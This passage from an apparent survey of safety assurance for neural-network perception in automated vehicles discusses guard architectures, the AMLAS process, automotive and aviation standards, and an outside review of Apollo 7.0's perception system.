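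*Safe Perception* (2022), for example, presents a hierarchical monitor for missed detections and describes its false-alarm rate as very low. An assurance case needs that rate as a number, along with the share of misses the monitor catches and the test conditions. A manufacturer would also have to measure both rates again for its own network, because different networks miss different objects.

### Relying on a guard instead of the network

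Some researchers would rather not base the safety argument on the network at all. They propose a guard, a simpler component that blocks dangerous actions and that engineers can analyse thoroughly, or an independent channel that can stop the vehicle. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby defend this position, as do Daniel Jackson and colleagues, whose certified control architecture requires the main controller to give a small monitor evidence that its next action is safe. The monitor checks this evidence instead of interpreting the whole scene.

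Several of the works above include versions of this idea. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates include an architecture with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues propose that a verified, simpler controller take over when a monitor detects a violation.

This approach is attractive because the network's errors become a nuisance instead of a danger. Below about 19 metres per second, for example, the emergency-braking car's radar is enough, so the case needs no φ for the camera. The manufacturer can then retrain the camera network without changing this part of the argument, provided that the network cannot override the radar.

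At 25 metres per second, the guard would need to detect the stopped car from at least 52.5 metres away. This is also a perception requirement, but engineers can write it in metres and test it without defining a car in pixels. The guard also needs a limit on false alarms, because a radar that mistakes a bridge for an obstacle will stop the car on an open road. A monitor that checks evidence depends on a perception requirement too. If the controller submits laser measurements to show that the road is clear, the case needs a claim that measurements passing the check never come from a blocked road.

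A simple guard is not enough for some hazards. A distance sensor can detect an obstacle, but it cannot read a stop sign or tell whether a traffic light is red. A guard against running a red light needs a camera and probably a second neural network, for which φ is again difficult to write.

The argument for two channels also depends on their independence. If the network and the guard fail independently, each in one approach out of a thousand, both fail in one out of a million. If fog blinds both in one approach out of 10,000, they fail together at least a hundred times as often. A reviewer should therefore distrust any case that multiplies the two failure rates without evidence of how often both channels fail together. With that evidence, a guard is the stronger choice for hazards that engineers can express as distances and speeds. The case still needs φ, but the guard makes it simpler and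 moves it to another component.

### Requirements in ordinary language

Others accept requirements in ordinary language and look for assurance in the way developers collect data, train the network and test it. The York process AMLAS takes this approach. Paterson and colleagues divide it into six stages:

1. Define the role of the network in the system and the limits of the safety claim.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the network, and justify the translation.
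3. Derive requirements for the training and test data.
4. Justify the choice of model and training method.
5. Verify the trained network on data that it has not seen.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

Each stage has an argument pattern with blanks for project details. The stages run alongside development, and a problem in one can send the team back to another. If tests show that the network fails in low sun, for example, the team may have to change the requirement in stage 2 and collect more images in stage 3.

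This approach covers matters that no formula about outputs can express, such as who labelled the images and whether the data include images taken in winter. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* reports that practitioners find it difficult to specify perception in advance and often rely on scenarios and descriptions of the operating domain. AMLAS also lets such teams build an argument while their understanding is still changing. Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aviation.

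A program can check that every blank in a pattern has an entry and that every claim has a document attached, but not whether the entry is true or whether "robust in all foreseeable weather" means the same to the team that wrote it and the team that tested it. The translation in stage 2 is the most critical step. If the network and system requirements are both written in ordinary language, only people can judge whether meeting the network requirement is enough to meet the system requirement. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can have dangerous results.

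The two styles are compatible, because the six stages allow a team to write the result of stage 2 as a formula. Claims about the origin of data and the competence of labellers belong in ordinary language, but the limit that determines whether the network passes should be formal. Writing it formally takes little extra work once engineers have agreed on the quantity, the tolerance, the conditions and the permitted rate of failure. If they cannot agree on these, they already disagreed about the requirement, and the ordinary wording made that hard to see.

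### What standards and regulators require

Manufacturers will usually write what the reviewer's rules demand, and the main documents leave the form of φ largely open.

| Document | What it asks for | Formal requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, artificial intelligence in road vehicles | A complete and consistent set of safety requirements, each traceable and justified, and a definition of the input space | Not among the requirements that Hawkins lists |
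| ISO 21448, hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Analysis of functional weaknesses and the situations that trigger them | No, mainly high-level guidance |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | A structured safety case that meets stated goals | No, the means are left to the manufacturer |
| Overarching Properties, aviation | Arguments for three properties of the product | No, engineers choose the method of proof |

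Under ISO/PAS 8800, every safety requirement must trace back to a system requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. Developers also have to justify that the refined requirements are enough. The stop-sign requirements in Hawkins's example are sentences with numbers. Engineers derive them through vehicle safety analysis under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics.

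Bloomfield and colleagues place UL 4600 among the approaches that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to demonstrate them. This is reasonable for a technology without an established method, but it means that two manufacturers can both follow the standard even if only one has a φ that a program could check. The United Nations regulation for driverless vehicles also requires structured evidence.

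In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. Paul and colleagues wrote their runway report for the Federal Aviation Administration, but it does not represent the agency's policy. They argue for these properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
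- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Intent is roughly the question of whether φ is sufficient, and correctness is whether the network meets it. Innocuity is the hardest for a neural network, because nobody can identify the parts that a requirement does not need. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to list the network's possible failures and to counter each one with a requirement on the network or on the component that receives its output. They infer that no part of the network can then do unacceptable harm. This follows only if the list is complete, which they concede is hard to prove.

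They also encode their requirements in SADL, a language for structured descriptions. The encoding can record each requirement's type, the component it applies to and its links to other requirements, so that a program can assemble the case when the evidence is available. It does not supply the missing tolerance, so no program could use it to check whether an estimate of 3 degrees is close enough to a true angle of 2 degrees.

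Paul and colleagues cite the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for the view that engineers need a detailed description of the operating conditions to set error tolerances. A manufacturer of aircraft systems would also have to consider ED-324/ARP6983, the joint standard of the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE.

### An outside review of Apollo

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) shows what such a review can find. It examines the perception system of Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway. The researchers described the road, analysed the hazards and set safety goals with risk levels. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, to turn the goals for the whole system into goals for its components.

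This produced 58 safety requirements, some for traditional software and some specific to machine learning. For each, the researchers listed the design choices that could satisfy it, searched Apollo's published material for them, and recorded a verdict with their reasons. Apollo met 38 of the 58 requirements at the design level, but it did not meet most of those specific to machine learning.

A positive verdict "at the design level" means that the design contains a suitable measure, but does not establish how well the measure works on the road. The 38 requirements are therefore not evidence that the perception network stays within an error limit. The negative verdicts are also limited, since they apply to one version of one system and to what its developers had made public. A manufacturer could answer them by producing the missing design decision. Recording where the researchers looked and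 why they reached each verdict helps a reviewer because the developer then knows exactly what to supply.
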